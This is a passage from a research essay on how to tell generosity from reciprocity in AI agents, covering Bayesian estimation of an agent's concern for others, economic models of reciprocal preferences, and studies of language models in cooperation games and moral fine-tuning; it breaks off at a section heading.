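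In the proof, we look for other changes that could hide a wrong λ. If we double our estimate of one agent's λ, we can keep its predicted behaviour the same by halving the payoffs we attribute to its partners. But we also observe the partners' choices, and with halved payoffs they would choose more randomly than they do.

That last step requires every agent to have the same β. If the partners were selfish and could have any β, halving their payoffs and doubling their β would leave their behaviour unchanged, and λ could be twice as large as we thought. Trained agents may well differ in how randomly they act, so I think this is a serious limitation. The theorem also assumes that agents know one another's intrinsic rewards, and that each responds to the others' actual behaviour according to the choice rule above.

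Villin and Dimitrakakis note that the rank condition is hard to check in practice and that an evaluator can't always choose which agents to observe. They therefore suggest using whatever groups are available and estimating how uncertain the answer is.

### Two ways to estimate λ

Both of their methods are Bayesian. They start with a range of rewards and values of λ that seem plausible in advance, then give more weight to those that fit the recorded behaviour. The first method, the direct reward posterior, works as follows:

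1. Guess every agent's intrinsic reward and λ.
2. For each group, calculate how agents with those rewards would behave in equilibrium, when each is responding to the others.
3. Calculate how probable the recorded actions would be under that behaviour.
4. Move the guess towards values that are plausible in advance and make the records more probable, add some random noise, and repeat.

After a warm-up period, the guesses form a sample of plausible explanations. If λ varies widely across that sample, the data are not enough to determine it.

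Calculating a new equilibrium for every guess is slow. The second method, the policy-oriented reward posterior, avoids this by describing the behaviour before trying to explain it:

1. For each group, find a range of policies that could have produced the recorded actions.
2. Guess every agent's intrinsic reward and λ.
3. Measure how far those policies are from good play if the guess is right.
4. Move the guess to reduce that distance, again with some noise, and repeat.

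Villin and Dimitrakakis tried two measures of distance. The imitation gap is the most that any agent could gain by switching to its best policy. The stability gap compares each agent's action probabilities with those the choice rule would give, with everyone's future behaviour held fixed. It takes less computation because it doesn't require finding a better policy. In their main benchmark, the second method took about 6 minutes with the stability gap, while the first took about 1 hour 45 minutes.

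### Results in random games

The benchmark consisted of randomly generated three-player games with 512 states. Four agents played in groups of three, so there were four possible groups. Every method received 200 recordings of 1,000 steps each, either all from one group or split between the four, so any advantage of using several groups didn't come from extra data. The table shows the error in λ, on a scale where random guessing scores 1.

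| Method | Four groups | One group |
|---|---|---|
| Policy-oriented, stability gap | 0.024 | 0.352 |
| Policy-oriented, imitation gap | 0.392 | 1.431 |
| Direct reward posterior | 0.040 | 0.059 |

Two existing methods, which used only one group, scored 0.855 (MAMQL) and 3.313 (MAAIRL).

Varying the partners made a large difference to both policy-oriented methods but little difference to the direct method, which did surprisingly well with one group, given that the theorem requires two. This may be because the recorded agents followed exactly the choice rule the method assumes, and because its starting assumptions about rewards ruled out some alternatives. The method was less reliable in four-player games, where its estimates got worse as the number of recordings increased.

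Since λ could be anywhere from −5 to 5, even the best result, an error of 0.024, means that a typical estimate was off by roughly half a unit. That is more than the 1/3 that separates a selfish agent from one that would help in the donation game.

Further tests showed that very random and very consistent behaviour were both hard to interpret. Estimates of λ were also more sensitive to the method's settings than estimates of intrinsic rewards.

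### Altruistic partners that didn't help

In the second experiment, three simulated chefs worked in pairs in a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked. One chef's goal was to get soups delivered, another's was to get them cooked, and the third's was to do both. All three were selfish or mildly antisocial, with λ between −0.25 and 0, so they might get in each other's way at the pot.

Villin and Dimitrakakis estimated each chef's reward, then replaced one chef in a pair with an AI. The AI maximised the estimated reward of the chef it replaced plus λ times the estimated reward of its teammate, and they could set λ to any value. The teammate pursued only its own true reward. They compared the results with those of an ideal partner that knew the true rewards.

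When given recordings of all three pairs, the policy-oriented method with the stability gap produced partners that behaved almost like the ideal at every level of altruism, even though the recordings contained no altruistic behaviour. Its error in the teammate's payoff was 0.025, compared with 0.330 when given recordings of only one pair.

MAMQL's error was 0.450. When the AI's λ was raised, its teammate did no better and sometimes did worse. Villin and Dimitrakakis attribute this to entangled estimates, meaning that the method hasn't properly separated what a chef wants for itself from how it feels about others. Suppose a chef blocks the pot out of spite, and the method estimates that the chef likes having it blocked. An AI that gives weight to the chef's interests will then help keep the pot blocked, even if the chef wants soup. Raising λ makes this worse because it puts more weight on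 the mistaken estimate.

Imitating the recorded chefs didn't solve the problem either. The imitating partner acted more like the ideal partner than MAMQL's did, but its error in the teammate's payoff was larger, at 0.548.

These experiments are good evidence that varied partners help when agents follow the assumed reward formula and choice rule. They don't show that trained agents do, because Villin and Dimitrakakis generated all the recordings from agents that followed both. The methods also require a full description of how the game works, and the kitchen, with 3,420 states, was the largest they could fit into their graphics card's memory.

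### When the weight depends on the partner

The model assumes that an agent's λ is the same for every partner, which is its most important limitation for separating generosity from reciprocity. It can represent an agent that helps in order to be repaid, because it counts future benefits, but not one that cares more about partners who have helped it.

We can add this with a reciprocity term. Suppose the agent's weight on its partner's payoff is λ + ρ if the partner helped last time, and λ otherwise. (This ρ is unrelated to the quantities that earlier formulas called ρ.) In a single round of the donation game with no later meetings, helping is worth

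$$-1 + 3(\lambda + \rho) \quad\text{or}\quad -1 + 3\lambda$$

depending on whether the partner helped last time. If the agent helps a helper, we learn only that λ + ρ is above 1/3. If it refuses to help a non-helper, we learn that λ is below 1/3. The table shows what helping is worth to four different agents.

| λ | ρ | Partner helped last time | Partner refused last time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
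| 0.3 | 0.1 | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| 0 | 0.5 | +0.5 | −1 |
| −0.5 | 1 | +0.5 | −2.5 |

All four agents help a helper. The last three refuse to help a non-helper, although the second is nearly generous enough to help anyone and the fourth would rather a non-helper did badly. Varying how much reward an agent gives up by helping would separate them. With b = 3, the second agent will give up as much as 0.9 for a non-helper and 1.2 for a helper, while the third will give up nothing for a non-helper and as much as 1.5 for a helper. The fourth would refuse to help a non-helper even if it gained a reward of 1 by helping.

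A model with a fixed λ would misdescribe these agents. For example, suppose the third agent has β = 2 and half of its partners helped last time. It helps 73% of the helpers and 12% of the others. If we fit a single λ to all of its choices, we get about 0.28, which predicts that it helps 43% of both groups. The estimate makes the agent look mildly generous to everyone, when it mostly helps partners who helped last time. Varying the partners makes a fixed λ identifiable, but it also changes the weight that a reciprocating agent puts on their outcomes.

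The opposite mistake is to treat all help an agent gives to those who helped it as reciprocity. *Rethinking Reciprocity* (Malmendier, 2020) gives a hypothetical example in which 65% of people share money unprompted and 80% share after receiving a small gift. A simple model would attribute all of the sharing after the gift to reciprocity, although the gift raised it by only 15 percentage points.

### How economists model reciprocal preferences

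Rabin (1993), in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*, points out that a fixed concern for others can't explain conditional cooperation. As shown earlier, a fixed λ in the donation game gives an agent the same incentive to help whether or not its partner helps.

In Rabin's model, agent i maximises

$$U_i = \pi_i + \tilde f_j\,(1 + f_i),$$

where $\pi_i$ is its own payoff, $f_i$ is how kind it is being to its partner, and $\tilde f_j$ is how kind it believes its partner is being. To calculate kindness, Rabin compares what a player gives the other with the midpoint between the most and least it could have given (ignoring options that are worse for both), then divides by the full range. In the donation game, helping always scores +1/2 and refusing −1/2. Helping is therefore worth −c + 1/2 with a partner the agent expects to help, and −c − 1/2 with one it expects to refuse.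 When c is below 1/2, mutual help and mutual refusal are both stable.

Rabin's model differs from the λ + ρ model when the stakes rise. If we double both c and b, an agent with weight λ + ρ makes the same choice as before. In Rabin's model, doubling c from 0.4 to 0.8 ends the help, because kindness has a fixed maximum value. He intended this because people seem less willing to sacrifice for fairness when they would lose a lot, though he doesn't claim to know where the threshold lies. An evaluator who measured ρ only at low stakes could easily overestimate how much the agent would do for a helper at high stakes.

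Rabin's model also accounts for intentions. If the partner has no choice but to cooperate, its cooperation doesn't count as kind, and the agent has no reason to return it. This makes the model harder to fit to a trained agent, because the evaluator has to estimate both what the agent wants and what it believes about its partner.

Charness and Rabin (2002), in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, use a simpler form that is easier to estimate. Player B maximises

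$$u_B = (1 - w)\,\pi_B + w\,\pi_A.$$

The weight w takes one value when B is ahead of A and another when B is behind, and it falls by θ if A has misbehaved.

They tested people in 29 games and compared how player B made the same choice after different moves by player A. In one set of games, B could leave both players with 400 or give up 25 so that A got 750:

| What A had done | Share of B players who gave up 25 |
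|---|---|
| Nothing (A had no choice) | 48% and 50% |
| Given up a large payoff so that B got something | 38%, 38% and 39% |
| Turned down an equal split of 550 each | 7% and 18% |

People helped much less often after the other player made a selfish move than when that player had no choice, but they helped no more often after a kind move. Across all the games where player B could give something up to help player A, B helped 44% of the time when A had no choice, 36% after A had helped and 11% after A had done harm, though the last figure comes from only 66 decisions. Charness and Rabin call the drop after harm "concern withdrawal".

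Charness and Rabin estimated w at 0.42 for a player who was ahead and 0.02 for one who was behind, and found that it fell by 0.11 after misbehaviour. (The paper prints the last figure with a minus sign, which would mean a rise under its formula, but the text describes a fall.) Dividing w by 1 − w converts it to the scale used for λ, which gives about 0.74 for a player who is ahead, or 0.46 after misbehaviour. These averages assume that everybody has the same preferences, and Charness and Rabin warn that they depend on the choice of games.

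Gjerstad (2006) and his co-authors fitted a related model to six existing data sets. In this model, the trade-off between one's own payoff and another's depends on both relative status and how kind the other has been. This is another reason to vary status and kindness separately in tests, as with inequity-averse agents.

Concern withdrawal also limits what an evaluator can infer from a refusal. If an agent's weight falls to λ − θ when its partner refuses to help, then the agent's refusal to help that partner shows only that λ − θ is below 1/3. The agent may still have λ = 0.5 and be willing to help most strangers. To measure λ, the evaluator needs a partner who had no chance to help or refuse, as in one of Cox's dictator games. The evaluator can then use the formula for helping rates to find a separate weight for each kind of partner. The weight for partners who had no choice is λ, the increase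 for helpers is ρ, and the decrease for those who refused is θ.

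## How language-model agents behave with and without repayment

An evaluator can have a language model play the donation game by describing the rules in its prompt. The model usually hasn't been trained on that game's payoffs, so we can't look up which behaviour its training rewarded. The evaluator often also gives the model a goal in the prompt. If that goal is to earn as many points as possible and the model refuses to help, it may only be following instructions.

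Early models seemed to cooperate largely regardless of the chance of repayment. In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) had Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 play 100-round prisoner's dilemmas against opponents that cooperated at random, so help was never repaid. They prompted the models to get as many points as possible in the long run. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 still cooperated more than people usually do, and mostly forgave opponents that defected less than 30% of the time. Llama 3 was uncooperative unless its opponent always cooperated. Newer models with a similar instruction give away much less.

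### One meeting, and four ways to repay help

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without reasoning (extended working before the answer). The models played four games:

- In the prisoner's dilemma, helping lowers a player's score by 1 and raises its partner's by 2.
- In a three-player public goods game, each unit contributed pays half a unit to every player.
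- In the traveller's dilemma, each player names a number from 2 to 5. Both get the lower number, and 2 points then move from the player who named the higher number to the other.
- In a trust game, one player decides whether to invest while the other decides whether to share the proceeds.

Every prompt told the model to maximise its own points and used labels such as "A0" and "A1" instead of the names of the games and actions. The models played in every possible combination three times and made more than 50,000 decisions.

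When players met only once and could not repay help, every model except GPT-4o almost always defected. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, but about 20% of the time in the public goods game. Tewolde and colleagues then added mechanisms that make cooperation worthwhile for a selfish player. The table gives average payoffs on a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates.

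| Setting | What can repay help | Average payoff | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single meeting | Nothing | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | The same partner, in later rounds | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation | Later partners, who see the player's record | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation with more detail | Later partners, who also see the records of the player's past partners | 0.23 | – |
| Mediation | A mediator that cooperates only if everyone delegates to it | 0.70 | 1.00 |
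| Contracts | Payments that depend on what each player does | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The last column comes from a simulation in which models that earn more become more common. With no mechanism, selection removed GPT-4o and the little cooperation it had contributed. With repetition, mediation or contracts, selection removed the models that used the mechanism badly, and cooperation became almost universal.

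Contracts and mediation repay help within the round. In the donation game, for example, players could agree that anyone who receives help pays the helper 2. Helping would then raise the helper's payoff by 1 instead of lowering it by 1. The models proposed the contracts and mediators themselves and voted on which to use.

This is strong evidence that recent models, when told to pursue their own points, cooperate mainly when doing so earns them more points. Their written reasoning also supports this. The most common justifications under the mechanisms, as judged by GPT-5.2, were the model's own payoff and strategic equilibrium. In single meetings, hardly any response mentioned trust or the welfare of others. But because every prompt set a selfish goal, the experiment can't show whether the same models would help a stranger if the prompt left the goal open.

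The reputation results are also hard to explain as a simple response to repayment. Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four kinds of mechanism can sustain full cooperation among selfish players if the game is likely enough to continue, yet reputation raised payoffs far less than contracts did. The models defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had just defected, but they also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record yet.

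### Making repayment more or less likely

The researchers also varied the continuation probability δ in the prisoner's dilemma. With a fixed partner, the average payoff was 1.86 at δ = 0.7, 1.77 at δ = 0.8 and 1.84 at δ = 0.9, where 1 means that everyone defects and 2 that everyone cooperates. A selfish agent with a tit-for-tat partner would help at all three values, because each exceeds c/b, which is 1/2 in this game. The similar payoffs therefore don't show whether the models ignored the chance of repayment. A test at δ = 0.3 would be much more informative, because a selfish agent should stop helping there.

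Under the simpler reputation system, the payoff fell as δ rose, from 1.54 to 1.41 to 1.32. Tewolde and colleagues call this counterintuitive, since a longer future gives players more reason to protect their reputation. I suspect the scoring explains some of it. The models played a fixed number of rounds, and the researchers gave later rounds less weight when δ was lower. The first round therefore counted for about 30% of the score at δ = 0.7 and a little over 10% at δ = 0.9. Models cooperated more with partners who had no record, so the same behaviour would have scored higher at the lower δ.

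### Longer recall, less cooperation

The chance of repayment also depends on how much of the past players can recall. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) varied how many previous rounds models could see, from none to 80. They tested seven open-weight models, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Mistral, in the same four kinds of game, played repeatedly. Two or three copies of one model played together for up to 500 rounds. The prompt told them to aim for long-term reward and stated the 99% chance of another round.

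With no recall, cooperation was close to zero in the public goods and trust games. Seeing two rounds raised it sharply for most models, as one would expect if they cooperate in order to be repaid. Seeing more rounds then often lowered it again. Of the 28 combinations of model and game, 18 showed this decline:

| Model and game | Cooperation with 2 rounds visible | Cooperation with 80 rounds visible |
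|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 92.1% | 20.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout, public goods | 82.6% | 45.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B, trust game | 51.2% | 9.5% |

In the other ten combinations, cooperation stayed at 95% or above.

The chance of meeting again was the same throughout, so the decline in cooperation can't come from a weaker prospect of repayment. Liu and colleagues think that an occasional defection provokes retaliation, and that a long record keeps both in the prompt for many rounds. To test whether the record's content mattered, they replaced it with an equally long, invented history of cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially, so the length of the prompt alone doesn't explain the decline. The results at 80 rounds varied a lot between repetitions, with only three repetitions per setting.

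An evaluator who compares a single meeting with the last round of a long game changes two things at once. If the model helps less in the last round, the cause may be the lack of repayment or the long record in its prompt. Giving the model a record of the same length and content in both conditions would remove this problem.

### Contributing when nobody benefits

In the experiments so far, the prompt told the models to pursue their own payoff. The main prompt in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) states no goal, though it says the group "must" reach a target and contains two hints at an equal split. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 to a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, a catastrophe destroys everyone's savings with probability p.

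If the risk is p, each player expects to keep 40(1 − p) when nobody contributes and keeps 20 when all six contribute a fair share of 20. The group therefore does best by contributing nothing when p is below 1/2 and by just reaching the target when p is above 1/2. In an earlier experiment where people played by the same rules, half of the groups met the target when p was 0.9, but none did when p was 0.1.

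Huynh and colleagues tested one production model from each of five companies, in 3,950 games altogether. When six copies of a model played together, four of the five models contributed roughly 20 each at every positive level of risk, while Grok 4.20 contributed about 35.

The most revealing case is p = 0, where there is no catastrophe to prevent, so contributing lowers a player's payoff and benefits nobody. This is the same check as setting the benefit to zero in the donation game. The table shows the average contribution per player, out of 40.

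| Model | Main prompt, p = 0 | Neutral wording, p = 0 | Own-payoff goal, p = 0 | Own-payoff goal, p = 0.1 | Own-payoff goal, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

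Four models contributed at p = 0 under the main prompt, which neither generosity nor repayment can explain. Replacing the moral language with neutral wording made little difference. Adding a sentence saying that only the player's own cash payoff matters almost eliminated contributions at p = 0 from Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, but both still contributed a full share at p = 0.1, where everyone would have been better off on average if no one had contributed. Only GPT-5.6 Luna went from contributing little at low risk to contributing a fair share at high risk.

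Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna hardly changed their contributions as the risk changed, and misunderstanding doesn't fully explain this. In separate questions, they mostly identified which strategy paid more, and their answers changed with the risk. Strong risk aversion could explain the contributions at p = 0.1, but not those at p = 0, which the questions didn't cover.

The models responded to their partners. Huynh and colleagues grouped each model with five scripted players that always contributed the same amount. For every model except Grok 4.20, the type of partner explained 69% to 92% of the variation in contributions, while the level of risk explained at most 5%. For a player that always made the best choice, risk would have explained half of the variation.

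When their partners never contributed, some models kept giving even after the target was out of reach. Qwen3-235B gave another 12.1 units on average and Grok 4.20 gave 11.1, while the other three gave almost nothing. The prompt didn't show the running total, so poor arithmetic may explain some of this waste.

Qwen3-235B also behaved in a way that could easily be mistaken for repayment-seeking. Alongside five partners that always contributed their fair share, it contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the tenth, and the group almost always missed the target by that one missing contribution. A repayment-seeker also stops helping in a known last round, but here stopping lowered Qwen3-235B's own expected payoff. At p = 0.9, keeping the last 2 units left it with an expected 2.2, while contributing them would have left it with 20 for certain. It may have learned last-round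 defection from texts about games where defecting benefits the player, though the experiment doesn't test this.

### When cooperation is also the ethical choice

Wording made a much larger difference in *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025), in which nine models played repeated prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games with no stated goal. One version described the games neutrally. In the others, cooperating meant reporting earnings truthfully to a business partner, protecting users' privacy or making a household cleaner without harming the environment.

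In the main experiments, each model's partner either always cooperated or always defected, so cooperating never earned anything back. A model might not have detected this at first. The table shows the percentage of rounds in which each model cooperated, or the share of its money it contributed, averaged over both games.

| Model | Reasoning model | Neutral description | Moral descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
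| GPT-4o-mini | No | 32.8 | 76.3 |
| GPT-4o | No | 20.1 | 68.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No | 34.0 | 55.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 19.9 | 48.7 |
| o3-mini | Yes | 20.1 | 46.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | 17.8 | 30.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 5.6 | 22.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 0.7 | 15.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | Yes | 0.0 | 7.9 |

(Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash can also reason at length, but Backmann and colleagues turned this off.)

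Every model cooperated more under the moral descriptions, but this isn't clear evidence of concern for the partner. A company that protects its users' privacy gives its competitor an advantage, but it may be protecting privacy for the users' sake or because breaking the rule seems wrong. The other player is the main beneficiary only in the business-partner version, and even there a model might be honouring a contract.

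The models also respond differently to their partners, which the averages don't show. Backmann and colleagues report how often each model matched its partner's previous move. Combined with the cooperation rates, these figures imply that under the neutral description Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated roughly 60% of the time with the partner that always cooperated and 8% with the one that always defected, which looks like conditional cooperation. The same calculation gives roughly 79% and 74% for GPT-4o-mini under the moral descriptions, so it hardly distinguished between the two partners.

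### Unfamiliar partners and scenarios

The Concordia contest tested whether cooperation carries over to new situations, but did not vary the chance of repayment. In the contest, described in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025), 25 teams wrote software to manage the memory and prompts of the same small model, Gemma 2 9B. The agents then faced unfamiliar partners in text-based scenarios that involved haggling over prices, agreeing on a pub, organising a strike, forming an alliance between villages or playing small games on a reality show.

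The average score was 0.426 on a scale from the lowest possible result to the highest, and only five agents clearly beat a simple baseline agent. Scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation or discouraging antisocial behaviour each lowered expected scores by 10 to 20 percentage points. Several teams said their agents did much better in the scenarios available during development, so the agents may have been partly fitted to those scenarios.

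The contest deliberately used situations where agents reach their own goals by finding mutual gains. A selfish agent skilled at spotting such gains could therefore outscore a generous agent that negotiated poorly. As Smith and colleagues note, one small model is also too little evidence to judge language models in general.

### Does reasoning make models less cooperative?

Tewolde and colleagues cite two 2025 papers, *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* by Li and Shirado and *Corrupted by Reasoning* by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, as evidence that reasoning models cooperate less and are more inclined to free-ride. Backmann and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Under the neutral description, the three reasoning models they tested cooperated 7% of the time on average, compared with 22% for the other six models. Under the moral descriptions, the averages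 were 23% and 50%.

These models differ in much more than reasoning, however. DeepSeek-R1 cooperated less than DeepSeek-V3, from the same company, but o3-mini and GPT-4o, both from OpenAI, had identical cooperation rates under the neutral description. A fairer comparison turns reasoning on and off in one model. When Tewolde and colleagues did this with Gemini 3 Flash, both versions almost always defected in single meetings and did about equally well under repetition (0.63 with reasoning and 0.65 without). But the instruction to maximise its own points had already pushed cooperation in single meetings close to zero, so reasoning could not have reduced it much further.

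In repeated games, Liu and colleagues found that removing the models' written reasoning often made cooperation decline more slowly as the models recalled more of the earlier rounds. Reasoning may therefore sometimes undermine cooperation that would have been repaid.

If reasoning reduces unrepaid cooperation, the model may be giving less weight to others' payoffs, or it may have inferred that its usual response earns nothing. A designer could distinguish these explanations by comparing cases where help greatly benefits the partner with cases where it benefits nobody. If reasoning only improves the model's understanding of the game, it should reduce the wasted help much more than the useful help.

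### Separating the explanations

A model may cooperate without repayment for at least four reasons. It may have learned a disposition to benefit others, it may be imitating texts about well-known games, the wording of the prompt may be steering it, or it may not be tracking the incentives. The table shows what each explanation, taken alone, predicts when the evaluator changes one feature of the test.

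| Explanation | Unfamiliar game with the same incentives | Neutral wording | Help benefits nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disposition to benefit others | Still helps | Still helps | Stops |
| Imitation of texts about the game | May stop | Still helps | May still help |
| Wording of the prompt | Still helps | Stops | Still helps |
| Failure to track incentives | Still helps | Still helps | Still helps |

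Hiding the name of a game is a weak control for imitation, because a model may recognise the prisoner's dilemma from its payoffs. Tewolde and colleagues found that models did best in the prisoner's dilemma, and suspect this is because the game is simple or appears often in training texts. A stronger control would change the numbers and the story too, for example by letting a model spend 7 credits to save a stranger 19.

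To test the effect of wording, the evaluator should vary the stated goal as well as the tone. Huynh and colleagues compared prompts that gave no goal with prompts that gave a selfish one, but they didn't tell models to care about the group's payoff. So we don't know whether contributions at p = 0 fell because the goal was selfish or because any clear goal makes models attend to payoffs.

Questions about the rules are a useful first check of whether an agent tracks incentives, and Fontana and colleagues were already using them in 2024. But three of the models that Huynh and colleagues tested could mostly identify the strategy with the higher payoff and still didn't act on it, so the evaluator also needs to include moves that can't benefit anyone. Showing the running total would help rule out arithmetic mistakes.

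A default of contributing a fair share best explains the unrepaid contributions at p = 0. In some models, a clear selfish goal can override this default. The default might come from training that rewards cooperative answers, or from the equal split being an obvious choice. The contributions aren't evidence of generosity, because nobody gained from them.

I would most like to see a test that runs a single round of the donation game with no stated goal, then repeats it with the partner's benefit set to zero. Both versions should use an unfamiliar story and neutral wording, and the prompt should make clear that nobody will ever learn what the model chose. If a model usually helped in the first version and rarely in the second, none of the other three explanations would easily account for the difference.

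## Training language models to cooperate, and what carries over

A designer who finds that a model won't help without repayment may want to train it to help anyway. This again risks goal misgeneralisation, because an agent trained only with partners who reciprocate may learn to help only those who help it, even if its reward includes its partners' payoffs.

A language model may also learn a rule that depends on the wording of the prompt. Suppose that in every training game the partner has just helped, more rounds are likely, and the prompt lists helping as the first option. A model that helps every time may have learned to help, to help those who have helped it, to help when it can expect repayment, or to pick the first option. More training on games like these would not favor the intended rule, because all four rules lead to the same choice.

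Pre-training could make this better or worse. A language model has already learned something about fairness and reciprocity from text, so brief training might strengthen a general idea that applies in many games. But that idea could be reciprocity rather than generosity, since the training games above fit both equally well.

### Rewarding a norm or the sum of payoffs

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, fine-tuned Gemma2-2b-it, a small open model, on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player got 3 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 4 and its partner got 0. These are the donation game's payoffs with 1 added to each, so cooperating still lowers the agent's payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 3.

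The prompt showed the payoffs and both players' previous moves, and called the two options "action1" and "action2". It asked the model to choose the action that would get the highest score. This wording stayed the same under all four rewards:

- The selfish reward was the agent's own payoff.
- The norm penalty took away 3 points if the agent defected after its partner had cooperated, and was otherwise zero. Tennant and colleagues call this reward deontological, after the view that morality consists of duties.
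- The sum reward, which they call utilitarian, added the two players' payoffs.
- The combined reward was the agent's own payoff with the norm penalty applied.

The table shows how much cooperating instead of defecting changes each reward in the current round.

| Reward | Partner cooperated last time | Partner defected last time |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | −1 | −1 |
| Norm penalty | +3 | 0 |
| Sum of payoffs | +2 | +2 |
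| Combined | +2 | −1 |

The norm penalty encodes reciprocity because it penalizes defection only against partners who have just cooperated. It doesn't depend on anyone's payoff. The sum reward is a team reward, so it applies regardless of the partner's previous move. An agent that learned each reward perfectly would cooperate conditionally under the combined reward and unconditionally under the sum reward. Under the norm penalty alone, it could either cooperate with defectors or defect against them.

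Training lasted 1,000 episodes, with five runs per reward. Against a tit-for-tat partner, the results were as follows:

- Agents with the selfish reward learned to defect.
- Agents with the norm penalty almost never defected against a cooperator, and came to prefer cooperation in general.
- Agents with the sum reward learned mutual cooperation.
- Agents with the combined reward cooperated about half of the time, but learned not to defect against cooperators.

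The combined result is what we would expect if the agent copied its partner's last move. Each episode began with a randomly chosen previous round, and two players who copy each other from a random start cooperate half the time on average.

The selfish agents' defection is more surprising, because tit-for-tat repays cooperation. Defecting isn't the best response to tit-for-tat when later rounds count, though Tennant and colleagues describe the learned defection as a classic equilibrium. Training probably credited each answer only with the reward from that round, as is common when fine-tuning language models. If so, the reward for cooperating never included the partner's later repayment, and the agents trained on the summed reward cooperated because of that reward alone.

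When two language models learned together, the selfish and norm-penalty agents behaved much as they had with tit-for-tat. The agents with the sum and combined rewards defected slightly more often.

Tennant and colleagues also tried to undo selfish training by training agents on the selfish reward for 500 episodes, then on the norm penalty or the sum for another 500. Cooperation rose, including when two models learned together, but not to the level of agents trained on a moral reward throughout. The gap may reflect the shorter moral training. In later tests the retrained agents played similarly to those never trained on the selfish reward, although they also report that agents trained on anything other than a purely moral reward fell further short of the moral standards.

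### What carried over to other games

The researchers tested the trained agents in the prisoner's dilemma and four other games, with the options renamed "action3" and "action4". The partner chose at random, so the agent couldn't influence the partner's later moves.

Whether these games can reveal generosity depends on how cooperating affects the outcome in each game. The table shows the average effect of choosing the option labelled "cooperate", assuming the partner is equally likely to make either move.

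| Game | Effect on the agent's payoff | Effect on the partner's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | −1 | +3 |
| Stag hunt | 0 | +3 |
| Chicken | −0.5 | +2.5 |
| Bach or Stravinsky | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Defective coordination | −1.5 | −1.5 |

In chicken, mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players. Bach or Stravinsky rewards players for making the same choice, though each prefers a different one. In defective coordination, the players get 4 each if both defect, 1 each if both cooperate, and nothing if they make different choices.

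The sum-trained agents cooperated almost all of the time in every game, whatever the partner had done. This looks generous in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken, but in defective coordination cooperating hurts both players, and defecting would have raised the total payoff. The agents seem to have learned to choose the cooperative option rather than the one with the highest total payoff, which were always the same in the prisoner's dilemma they trained on.

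This is a fairly clear case of goal misgeneralisation. Tennant and colleagues similarly suggest that the agents developed a general bias towards cooperating because they were trained on a game where mutual cooperation was best. They also suggest that the agents may have been unable to take the partner's previous move into account.

The agents trained with the norm penalty still almost never defected against a cooperator, but they mostly defected after a defection. During training they had generally preferred to cooperate, but a tit-for-tat opponent keeps cooperating with an agent that cooperates, so they had fewer chances to respond to a defection. The penalty also did not depend on how they treated defectors.

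Their low rate of norm violations carried over to all the games, but this doesn't show concern for partners. In defective coordination, obeying the norm makes both players worse off on average. The sum-trained agents also did as well on the norm as the agents trained on it, because an agent that always cooperates can't break a rule against defecting. Distinguishing unconditional cooperation from reciprocity therefore requires looking separately at how the agents respond to cooperators and to defectors, not just at how well they obey the norm.

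Some of what carried over may have been an even simpler habit of choosing a particular position or label. When Tennant and colleagues reversed both the rows and the columns of the payoff table, the selfish agents appeared more cooperative than the moral ones. They chose cooperation about as often as they had previously chosen defection, apparently because cooperation now occupied defection's old position. Similarly, when the meanings of the original labels were swapped, the selfish agents kept choosing "action2", which now meant cooperation.

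In the main transfer tests, the cooperative option stayed in the same position in the table, so an agent could look moral by choosing the same position as before. But the agents behaved similarly when the payoffs appeared in sentences instead of a table. Their choices became closer to random in a story with no numerical payoffs, about flatmates deciding who should clean, though the morally trained agents still leaned towards cooperating.

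These tests can show whether cooperation is conditional, because the random partner sometimes cooperates and sometimes defects. They can't distinguish generosity from a habit of choosing one option, except in defective coordination, where the result suggests habit. They also don't rule out that the agent cooperated because it expected repayment. The partner's moves were random, but according to the prompt, the agent had played this partner before, so it had some reason to expect another meeting.

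### Fine-tuning on a utility function

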